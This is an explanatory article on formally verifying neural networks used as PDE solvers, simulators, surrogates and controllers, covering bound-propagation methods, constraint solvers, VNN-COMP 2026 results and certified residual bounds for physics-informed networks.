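# Formal verification of neural networks in scientific simulation, control and the solution of differential equations

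## Why tests at sample points are not enough for a learned model inside a physical calculation

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove a statement about a trained network for every input in a continuous region, known here as a region guarantee. Ordinary testing checks only a finite list of inputs. Researchers developed much of the method for image classifiers and now apply it to networks that replace part of a physical calculation, such as the solution of an equation, a slow simulator or the controller of a machine. In these applications, a proof about the network is only part of what an engineer needs, because the engineer cares about a temperature, a concentration or a position, and relating the network's output to that quantity takes several more steps of argument.

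Tests at sample points can miss a network's largest errors. PDEBench, a public benchmark for learned solvers, includes a network for the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater while some of it sticks to the soil. The network approximates the solution in under three thousandths of a second, while a classical solver takes about a minute. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi et al., 2024) reports measurements of the network's residual, the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the equation at a given place and time. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points and 21.09 among a million. The network's concentration also differed from a numerical solver's by as much as 0.99, on a solution that runs from 0 to 1.

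Random test points can easily miss large residuals that fill only a small part of the domain. If they fill one hundred-thousandth of it (the true fraction could be larger or smaller), 10,000 independent random points miss them about 90% of the time, while a million points almost never do. The problem gets worse with more inputs. A region that spans a tenth of each input's range fills a hundredth of the domain for this network, which has only two inputs, position and time, but would fill a millionth with six. Even a sample that lands among the large residuals will probably understate the peak, since, as *Learn and Verify* (2026) points out, random points are unlikely to hit the exact location of the largest violation.

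Sampling does not always underestimate the maximum this badly. Eiras and colleagues ran the same comparison on three other networks. For Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, the larger sample raised the maximum about fifteenfold, from 0.0012 to 0.018. For the Schrödinger and Allen-Cahn equations, the maximum barely changed. Someone who has only the 10,000-point result cannot tell how much a larger sample would raise it.

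### Networks, equations and residuals

Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, a neural network is an ordinary function. A tutorial, *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), works with one small enough to write out:

u(x) = b + v₁ tanh(w₁x + c₁) + … + v₃₂ tanh(w₃₂x + c₃₂)

Here tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve, and b, v, w and c stand for 97 numbers set by training. Larger networks stack many such layers, each feeding the next. The diffusion-sorption network has seven hidden layers of 40 units. For a network of any size, a statement such as "the output stays below 3 for every x between 0 and 1" is either true or false, and one can hope to prove it.

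The networks treated here play four roles, which differ in what goes in and what comes out:

- A PDE solution takes a place and a time and returns the value of a physical field there.
- A simulator takes the present state of a system and returns a later state, and a program usually calls it again on its own output.
- A design surrogate takes a description of a design and returns its predicted performance. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), for example, such a network replaces most runs of a slow detector simulator while an optimiser adjusts the detector's parameters.
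- A controller reads the state of a machine and returns an action.

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its rates of change, and a partial differential equation (PDE) does so for a function of several variables. In the tutorial's one-variable example, the unknown function u is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, is zero at both ends, and satisfies −u″(x) = π² sin(πx), where u″ is the second derivative. The solution is u(x) = sin(πx). If the network replaces u, the two sides of the equation no longer match exactly, and the residual at x is their difference, −u″(x) − π² sin(πx).

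A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns by shrinking that gap. The tutorial uses 50 evenly spaced collocation points between 0.01 and 0.99. An optimiser adjusts the network's 97 weights to reduce the training loss, which is the average squared residual at those points plus a penalty for missing the required zeros at the two ends. The method needs no examples of the correct solution, which is much of its appeal. The derivatives are exact because a computer can differentiate the network's formula directly. But the training loss does not depend on the residual between the collocation points, which are 0.02 apart.

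The residual also differs from the solution error, which is the distance between the network's function and the true solution. We can compute the residual at any point, but we usually don't know the solution error, because computing it would require the true solution that the network is meant to provide.

### Functions that pass at every training point

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. The equation is f(x) = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, whose only solution is the zero function, and the training points are 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. Consider a function that is zero at each training point, climbs to 1 within a distance of 2⁻ⁿ, stays at 1 until just before the next training point, and then drops back to zero. This function has zero training error but a maximum error of 1.

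Adding points makes the problem worse, because the function equals 1 on a share 1 − n·2¹⁻ⁿ of the interval, which is about 98% for n = 10 and more than 99.99% for n = 20. The same trick works for real differential equations. Mukherjee and colleagues add this function to the right-hand side of an equation of motion and solve the altered equation. The solution passes the test at every training point but follows the wrong law nearly everywhere else.

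*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. For any finite set of sample points and any other point inside the domain, the paper constructs a smooth bump that equals 1 at the chosen point and vanishes at every sample, along with all the derivatives that the training loss uses. Adding a multiple of this bump to a candidate solution can change the value at the chosen point by any amount without changing the loss, so the sampled residuals alone cannot certify the value there.

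Both results concern functions in general, and a particular network may be unable to produce such a bump, as Anwer and colleagues say. The functions in the first counterexample also need a slope of 2ⁿ, which exceeds a million for n = 20. Whether samples are enough depends mainly on how steep the function can be. If someone can prove that the residual in the tutorial's problem never changes faster than some rate L, then the 50 samples give a proven bound on it everywhere, because every x lies within 0.01 of a collocation point and the residual there can exceed the sampled maximum by at most 0.01 × L. But L must hold over the whole interval, so proving it is already a verification problem.

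In practice, a trained network can nearly satisfy an equation at the sample points and still violate it between them. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, trained a standard PINN on the convection equation, which carries an initial shape along at constant speed. When that speed was high, the network returned zero over most of the domain even though its training loss had fallen. In regions where the residual was large, it dipped sharply at the collocation points and was high between them. On the wave equation, a network that earlier researchers had trained successfully with 10,201 points failed with 144, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding a penalty on the slope of the residual fixed the failure with the same 144 points.

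A larger set of fresh random points immediately exposed these failures, so they are fairly easy to catch. The diffusion-sorption network is more worrying because 10,000 random points were not enough.

### Why physical use makes rare errors matter

In a physical calculation, one wrong output from a learned model often affects later results, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million does not carry that mistake over to the next photograph.

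Feedback is one reason. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, put a network in place of the cloud physics in ICON, a global climate model. The network's output changes the simulated atmosphere, and the changed atmosphere supplies its next input, so an error can push the simulation into states that the test set never contained. They scored each version on held-out data with R², on which 1 means perfect prediction, and then ran it inside the climate model:

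| Training samples | R² on held-out data | Time before the coupled model failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 0.74 | none in a 10-year run |

Versions with better scores lasted longer, but the score alone cannot be used to tell which versions are safe. The version that failed after six years scored less than 0.01 below one that survived all ten. The network occasionally predicted slightly negative amounts of water, and without a rule that reset them to zero, the simulation crashed within days. That rule and a second one, which capped extreme rates of change, typically acted at fewer than 0.1% of grid points in a time step, so the errors they corrected barely affect an average over held-out data.

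Learned controllers operate in the same kind of loop. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a controller trained to copy an expert can make errors in operation that exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

Pervez and Locatello (2026) observe in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* that learned simulators can match classical solvers over short periods but lose accuracy rapidly over long ones. This happens because repeated time steps allow errors to compound. The problem is much less severe when the motion is periodic or settles to rest, according to *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026).

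Optimisers cause a different problem because they search for the design with the best predicted performance rather than choosing inputs at random. They can therefore select a design because the surrogate greatly overestimates its performance. *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren, 2025) reports that gradient search through a surrogate often ends at such designs. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of millimetre-wave circuit elements, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that is predicted to be nearly perfect but fails in the true solver, even though the surrogate is accurate on held-out data.

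### Soundness, completeness and the five links

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a claim about a network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verifiers from a safety perspective. A sound verifier never accepts a false claim, and a complete one also proves every true claim, given enough time.

Random testing is unsound as a verifier because it can accept false claims. A tester with 10,000 points would have accepted the false claim that the squared residual of the diffusion-sorption network never exceeds 0.01. Sampling can refute a claim with one bad point, but it cannot establish one over a continuous region without further information. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not proved" is sound. Useful sound verifiers compute an upper limit on the quantity in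 question, and the practical issue is how far that limit lies above the true maximum. For the diffusion-sorption residual, Eiras and colleagues obtained a limit of 21.34, close to the value of 21.09 found by sampling.

Even a sound verifier proves only the claim that someone gives it, about the object that someone gives it. To see what else a physical conclusion requires, write p for the concentration that the running program prints, û for the network's value in exact arithmetic, u for the true solution of the equation, and c for the concentration in the actual ground. Then

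|p − c| ≤ |p − û| + |û − u| + |u − c|

and a tight limit on one of the terms on the right is little help if another is large or unknown. A full argument has five links.

1. A precise claim over a region, for example a limit on the squared residual for every position between 0 and 1 and every time up to 500. Without it, the proof may cover fewer inputs than the calculation actually visits.

2. A bound on the network over that region. Without it, the only evidence is a sampled maximum, which for the diffusion-sorption network was too low by a factor of at least 19,000.

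3. Transfer from that bound to a physical quantity, which here means a limit on |û − u|. Without it, a small residual can accompany a wrong answer: *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) shows a PINN with an almost zero residual and a temperature field far from the exact one.

4. Agreement between the proved model and the running program, the term |p − û|. Most verification methods assume exact real numbers, while computers round, and George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, add that exporting a network to another file format or preparing its inputs differently can also change the function. Without this link, the proof concerns a network that nobody runs.

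5. Agreement between the equations and the physical system, the term |u − c|. The diffusion-sorption equation in this example assumes soil with a porosity of 0.29, meaning that pores make up 29% of its volume. At a porosity of 0.35, with every other constant unchanged, the coefficient that sets how fast the contaminant spreads would be about a fifth larger at full concentration. Without this link, even a flawless proof may describe some other patch of ground.

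## How a network's output is bounded over a whole region

A verifier cannot evaluate a network at infinitely many inputs, so it computes with whole sets of inputs at once. The methods differ mainly in how much they remember about where each number came from, and a very small network is enough to show this:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network has one input, two hidden units and one output. It computes the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1].

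### Intervals

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the upper limit uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight, and the lower limit does the reverse. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier applies it to both limits. In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], each ReLU lies in [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2].

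That answer is sound, but the upper limit is twice the true maximum. Reaching y = 2 would require x to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. The separate intervals don't capture the fact that both units read the same x. Deep networks lose information in this way at every layer, and the limits can become too wide to be useful. However, the method takes only roughly as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

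### Linear bounds

CROWN bounds each unit with straight lines instead of constants, so the bounds still depend on x. Suppose an earlier calculation has shown that a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Over that range, ReLU(z) lies below the chord u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the two chords are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels the x terms and gives an upper bound of 1. With zero as the lower line for both units, the result is [0, 1], which is the true range.

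In a larger network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. Eiras and colleagues describe it as replacing each layer's units with lines in terms of the previous layer until only the network's inputs remain. The sign of each coefficient decides which line to use, so an upper bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) needs the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second. The result is a lower bound of the form F(x) ≥ a·x + b that holds for every x in the box. The verifier finds the minimum of the right-hand side by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower end and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper end.

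All of the looseness in the bound comes from ReLU units whose input z can change sign within the region. If z stays positive, ReLU(z) is z, and if z stays negative, it is 0, so neither case needs an approximation.

The verifier can also choose the slope of each lower line. If it picks slope 1 for the first unit of the example and slope 0 for the second, it gets y ≥ x, and the lower limit falls to −1. If it picks the same slope for both, the terms cancel and the lower limit is 0. CROWN sets these slopes by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the limit is looser but still holds, rounding error aside.

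The same idea works for smooth activations such as tanh, which PINNs commonly use. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds about 0.77 in absolute value, so over an input range of width w the chord differs from the curve by at most about 0.1w². That is 0.004 for a width of 0.2 and 0.001 for a width of 0.1. An interval for the same unit can be as wide as the input range. Halving the range therefore tightens linear bounds about fourfold but intervals only about twofold. Bounding a PINN's residual also requires bounds on the network's derivatives, which take extra work.

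### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to settle a claim, a verifier can split the problem and try again on each part. For example, intervals over the whole region give an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. Over [0, 1], the first ReLU lies in [0, 1] and the second is exactly 0, so intervals give [0, 1]. Over [−1, 0], the two ReLUs swap roles and intervals again give [0, 1], so splitting at zero makes the bound exact and proves the claim.

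The verifier does not have to cut the region exactly at zero. If it divides the region into thirds, the middle piece gives [0, 2/3], whose upper limit is still twice too high, but the two outer pieces give an upper limit of 1 and the claim follows. In general, the verifier discards every piece on which the bound proves the claim, searches the others for a counterexample, and splits them if it finds none.

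The verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a unit, which is "on" (z ≥ 0) or "off" (z ≤ 0). In the example the two splits are equivalent. Deep inside a network, however, the inputs that turn a unit on do not form a box, so β-CROWN applies the condition through a multiplier β. In the case x ≥ 0, the example network reduces to y = x, but the minimum of x over the original box is still −1. Since βx cannot be negative in this case, y ≥ x − βx for any β ≥ 0, and choosing β = 1 gives y ≥ 0. The optimiser searches for good values of β along with the slopes α.

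A ReLU network with n units that can switch between on and off has at most 2ⁿ combinations of unit states. The network is linear within each combination, so checking every combination with a linear program is a complete method. Splitting the input region of a smooth network into smaller boxes is not quite complete, because if the true maximum exactly equals the claimed limit, the boxes around the maximum can stay inconclusive however small they become.

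### Why exact verification is hard in general

In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

One of those problems is 3-SAT. It starts with variables that are either true or false and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to find an assignment that makes every clause true. A network can encode it as follows. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause over a, b and c becomes

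1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all are false. The sum over all clauses reaches the number of clauses only when every clause holds.

There is a loophole, because setting every input to 1/2 makes a + b + c equal to 1.5 and satisfies every clause at once. The network therefore needs a second output that rules out fractions, and a shifted copy of the running example does the job:

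1/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x)

This term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. If the property requires these terms to sum to zero, every input must be 0 or 1, representing true or false. A 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses gives a network with c + 2v hidden units, which is quick to write down, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This is a worst-case result and does not mean that every such network is hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers settled all 100 within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds.

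The encoding also needs one input for every variable, and many physical problems have few inputs. In a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 40 ReLU units, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. Forty lines cut a plane into at most 821 pieces, so almost none of the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) on-off combinations occur.

### Splitting the inputs of physical problems

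A network that solves a PDE in one to three space dimensions has two to four inputs, counting time. A controller has about as many inputs as the machine has state variables. A network that takes a small colour image from the CIFAR collections has 3,072 inputs.

If a verifier cuts each input's range into 100 pieces, two inputs give 10,000 boxes and six give a trillion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, so the two-input case fits in a single batch. Verifiers need far fewer boxes than a uniform grid because they split only where the bound is inconclusive, which lets them settle large, easy regions in a few steps. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs when the output is close to the claimed limit over much of the region.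 For images, verifiers usually split units instead of inputs.

### Solvers: Reluplex, Marabou and dReal

Another family of methods uses a constraint solver to search for a counterexample and proves the claim by showing that none exists.

Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, satisfies the linear constraints, and then repairs the pairs that do not fit the ReLU function. In the example, the solver can test whether y reaches 1.5, with a and b as the outputs of the two units. It may start with x = 0 and a = b = 0.75, which satisfies a + b ≥ 1.5 and keeps both outputs between 0 and 1. But ReLU(0) is 0, so a is wrong. Moving x to 0.75 corrects a, but b should then be 0. Moving x to −0.75 corrects b but makes a wrong again. When repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤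 0. If x ≥ 0, b is 0 and a would have to be at least 1.5, but a cannot exceed 1. The case x ≤ 0 fails in the same way, so y never reaches 1.5.

Reluplex delays splitting a unit into its on and off cases for as long as possible, since many units never need it. Marabou, its 2019 successor, accepts other piecewise-linear activations, tightens the bounds on each unit during the search and can spread the cases over many processors. Mixed-integer programming represents each on-or-off choice with a variable that equals 0 or 1.

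Many physical models contain sines, exponentials or tanh, and no algorithm can decide every formula that mixes such functions. dReal avoids this limit by allowing a numerical tolerance, δ. It uses interval arithmetic to narrow a box of candidate counterexamples, discarding the parts that cannot contain one and halving the rest. Its answer is either "unsat", which means that no counterexample exists, or "δ-sat", which means that one exists to a version of the claim that dReal has made stricter by δ. That counterexample may or may not violate the original claim.

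dReal also accepts the max function, so the running example will serve. The claim y < 1.0005 is true. With δ = 0.001, dReal may look for points where y ≥ 0.9995, find x = 1 and return "δ-sat". With δ = 0.0001, it needs y ≥ 1.0004, which no point satisfies, so it must return "unsat". It is easy to mistake δ for an error margin on whatever dReal proves. In fact an "unsat" answer is a proof of the original claim for any δ, and a large δ only makes dReal fail to prove more true claims. For the claim y ≤ 1, which holds with equality at both ends, no positive δ guarantees a proof.

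Li and colleagues argue that solver-based methods generally scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Their group develops a rival verifier, α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN and branch and bound, so they have an interest in the comparison. The latest competition is consistent with their argument, since its best tools all ran bound propagation on graphics processors. But neither Marabou nor dReal took part, and the fourth-place tool, NeuralSAT, combines bound propagation with the clause-learning search of modern logic solvers.

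### What verifiers can settle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between neural network verifiers. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool settles it by proving the property or producing a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition, which Ladner and colleagues presented in July, had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances.

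α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 and settled 94% of the instances. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,279 points and 92%. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,814.

Five benchmarks in the main track come from control or power engineering:

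- ACAS Xu networks tell an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.
- The cersyve networks are safety certificates for small control tasks, and the property must hold over the whole bounded state space.
- LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a controller for a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane.
- LinearizeNN tests whether a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft stays close to a set of simpler linear models.
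- ml4acopf networks predict generator settings for a power grid, and the property limits how far a prediction may violate the grid's constraints.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
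| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ml4acopf | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 min | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 |

The last three columns show how many instances each tool settled. The best tools now settle nearly all instances of low-dimensional control problems of this size. Progress on ACAS Xu has been large since the original verification runs, which took from seconds to days and in some cases never finished.

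The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Only the top two tools proved any of the 68 true properties in LSNC-ReLU, which has just 275 parameters. Yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel vary, whereas a stability proof, as in LSNC-ReLU, has to cover a large part of the state space.

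Much of the success comes from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses CROWN and α-CROWN without any branching. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties on ACAS Xu, 14 of 59 on LinearizeNN and none of 6 on cersyve. Agate, an early prototype, uses plain intervals, which give cruder bounds, but it splits the input region into many boxes. It proved 85 of the 139 properties on ACAS Xu, where the networks have five inputs.

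These results somewhat overstate how well the tools would do on new problems. Entrants tune their settings to the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks, including LSNC-ReLU. In LSNC-ReLU, the quadrotor's motion is modelled by a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations. None of the 30 benchmarks involves the residual of a differential equation.

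### Wrong answers from verifiers

A wrong answer costs 150 points, against 10 for a right one, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one in the main track:

| Tool | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright gave no wrong answers. The counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, but only a false proof makes a verifier unsound. Agate's developer attributes its wrong answers to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's wrong answer was on SoundnessBench, a synthetic test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On the control benchmarks, ACT gave three wrong answers on ACAS Xu, and nnenum gave one on ACAS Xu and one on cersyve.

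The table probably undercounts false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if the extremes it found are safe. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but SobolBox still earned full marks on LinearizeNN, with 59 claimed proofs. It had not proved those answers, though they were probably right, since eight other tools also settled all 60 instances.

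On a set of small image-recognition transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its reported proofs may be wrong. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

Rounding also makes it harder to tell whether a property holds. In 2025 some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, and the VNN-COMP organisers published two sets of results, which differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place. In 2026 they gave full points for a counterexample that missed the required output by up to 0.0001, but did not count it against a tool that claimed a proof. Under this rule, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs and Vibecheck found 17 counterexamples on an adaptive cruise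 control benchmark with only 50 instances. These add up to 51, so the two tools gave opposite answers on at least one instance and both received full points for it.

A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is a stricter rule that would require solvers to supply a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

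## Bounding derivatives and equation residuals

The verifiers described so far bound a network's output. That is enough to check a PINN's initial condition, but the residual also contains the network's derivatives, and bounds on a function's values don't bound its derivatives. For example, 0.001 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1 and its second derivative reaches 1,000. If a network's error had this form, the network could stay within 0.001 of the true solution everywhere and still have a large residual.

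Burgers' equation is a convenient example:

u_t + u·u_x − (0.01/π)·u_xx = 0

Here u is a velocity, u_t is its rate of change in time, and u_x and u_xx are its first and second derivatives in space. In the standard test problem, t runs from 0 to 1 and x from −1 to 1, the initial velocity is −sin(πx), and the velocity stays at zero at both ends. To bound a PINN's residual, a verifier must bound u and all three derivatives, then combine those bounds without making the result too loose.

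Eiras and colleagues built ∂-CROWN, which extends CROWN's linear bounds to the first and second derivatives of a fully connected network. It gives certified limits on the squared error in the initial condition, in the boundary conditions and in the equation itself. Mukherjee and colleagues derive limits on the solution error from these same kinds of error.

### Derivatives, layer by layer

A hidden layer takes the outputs z of the layer before it, forms the weighted sums y = Wz + b, and applies tanh to each. The chain rule gives the layer's derivatives in terms of the previous layer's derivatives, with a dash for a derivative with respect to one chosen input, such as x:

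new z′ = tanh′(y) · Wz′

new z″ = tanh″(y) · (Wz′)² + tanh′(y) · Wz″

At the network's inputs, z′ is 1 for x and 0 for t, and z″ is 0 for both. After the last hidden layer, the output weights turn z′ into u_x and z″ into u_xx. The squared term is one reason second derivatives are hard to bound. A single unit tanh(10x) has a slope of at most 10, but its second derivative reaches about 77.

∂-CROWN first runs ordinary CROWN, which gives linear bounds on every y in terms of t and x. It then bounds tanh′ and tanh″ above and below by straight lines over the range of each y. The graph of tanh′ is a bell curve, concave in the middle and convex on both sides. If y lies between 0 and 0.5, the curve is concave, so the chord lies below it and any tangent lies above it. The chord and the tangent at 0.25 are never more than 0.056 apart, while a plain interval for tanh′ over the same range is 0.21 wide.

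If the range of y includes an inflection point, ∂-CROWN draws a line from one end of the curve that is tangent to it elsewhere. If the range covers the whole middle of the bell, two different upper lines are valid, as is any weighted average of them. tanh″ has three inflection points and requires ten cases. When Eiras and colleagues replaced the lines in the mixed cases with constants and gave both versions 10,000 seconds on Burgers' equation, the bound on the squared residual loosened from 13 to 434.

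### McCormick envelopes

The recursions multiply quantities that both vary with t and x, and so does the term u·u_x in the equation. ∂-CROWN bounds such products with McCormick envelopes, which are linear bounds on a product of two quantities with known limits. Suppose that u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and u_x between −2 and −1. Then u − 0.4 and u_x + 2 are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying it out gives

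u·u_x ≥ 0.4u_x − 2u + 0.8

In the same way, (u − 0.4)(−1 − u_x) ≥ 0 gives

u·u_x ≤ 0.4u_x − u + 0.4

The upper limit of u gives one more bound in each direction.

For example, suppose that at some fixed position u rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 over a short time, while u_x rises steadily from −2 to −1. Interval arithmetic bounds the product between −1.2 and −0.4, because it combines values from different times, such as the final u and the initial u_x. With the McCormick bounds, the lower limit stays at −0.8 and the upper limit rises from −0.8 to −0.6. The true product also runs from −0.8 to −0.6, so in this case the McCormick bounds give its exact range.

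Linear bounds also preserve cancellation between the terms of the equation, which matters because u_t nearly cancels the other two terms in an accurate PINN.

In practice, u and u_x are nonlinear, so ∂-CROWN replaces them with its linear bounds, as CROWN does. The residual then lies between two linear functions of t and x.

LiRPA, a general tool that applies linear bounds to any computation, can also bound derivatives, but it traces each one back to the inputs. ∂-CROWN instead reuses the bounds on y that it has already computed at each layer. This may loosen the bound on a single box, but the work for each derivative grows linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically.

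### Splitting the worst box

These bounds are far too loose to be useful over the whole domain, so ∂-CROWN splits the domain into boxes. It first samples the residual to estimate its true extremes. It then repeatedly picks the box whose certified bound lies furthest beyond the sampled extremes, cuts it into four equal pieces, and bounds each piece. After a set number of splits, the highest upper bound among the remaining boxes is an upper bound for the whole domain. The samples only guide the choice of box, so the result is sound even if poor samples slow the search.

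Eiras and colleagues compared several methods on the squared residual of the Burgers network, with about 10,000 seconds for each:

| Method | Splits | Certified limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain intervals, worst box first | 5,000,000 | 2,780 |
| LiRPA, worst box first | 19,000 | 178 |
| ∂-CROWN, even splitting | 160,000 | 151 |
| ∂-CROWN, worst box first | 130,000 | 13.0 |

Plain intervals give much looser bounds, even though they are fast enough to split about 40 times as often as ∂-CROWN. The choice of box matters about as much as the choice between ∂-CROWN and LiRPA. For the initial and boundary conditions, which involve no derivatives in this problem, ∂-CROWN and LiRPA both reduce to CROWN and give nearly the same bounds.

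Even the best limit in the table is about 700 times the largest value found by sampling, 0.018. Two million splits closed most of that gap, lowering the limit to 0.103, but took 280,000 seconds.

### Four certified networks

Eiras and colleagues certified four PINNs, each with two inputs, position and time. They took the designs, and in one case the trained weights, from earlier papers. The Schrödinger network returns two numbers, the real and imaginary parts of a quantum wave. The Allen-Cahn equation describes how the components of an alloy separate. The residuals in this table are squared:

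| Equation | Hidden layers × units | Largest of a million samples | Certified limit | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 280,000 s (3 days) |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 1.2 million s (14 days) |
| Allen-Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 670,000 s (8 days) |
| Diffusion-sorption | 7 × 40 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 2.4 million s (28 days) |

The first two certificates bound the squared residual, which makes them look looser than they are. For the Burgers equation, the certified bound on the square is nearly six times the sampled maximum. For the residual itself, the bound is 0.32 and the sampled maximum is 0.13, a factor of 2.4. The true maximum lies between these two values.

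Readers cannot use the table to rank the networks, because residuals of different equations have no common scale. Multiplying an equation by 10 leaves its solutions unchanged but makes the squared residual 100 times larger.

For the last two equations, the certificates are tight, but the networks are poor. The sampled points are needed to show this, because a loose method could also give a limit of 21.34 for a good network. One of these points violates the equation by almost that much, so looseness accounts for only about 1% of the limit. More splitting will therefore not help, and the network needs retraining. A comparison with numerical solvers supports this. The largest error of the Allen-Cahn network was 0.86, on a solution that runs from −1 to 1, while the Burgers network was never off by more than 0.004 at the points compared.

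### What a certificate costs

The initial and boundary conditions were quick to certify because they involve one varying input instead of two and at most a first derivative. Most took between one and ten minutes. The residual accounts for almost all of the computing time. Certifying it for the Burgers network took about 350 times as long as the 13 minutes spent training the network.

The diffusion-sorption certificate took 28 days. A classical solver needs about a minute for the same equation, so it could run roughly 40,000 times in that period. A PINN of this kind represents the solution for one set of initial and boundary conditions, so the certificate covers only that solution. It's hard to see a practical reason to certify such a network when a good solver exists. The case is better where the certificate itself is the goal, as in a mathematical proof, or where one network replaces many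 solver runs.

These times were measured on a MacBook Pro's CPU, and a GPU would probably shorten them a great deal, but more inputs would still be a problem. Splitting a box into four two million times leaves about six million boxes. An equally fine even grid over four inputs (three space dimensions and time) would have about 36 trillion, although greedy splitting would need fewer.

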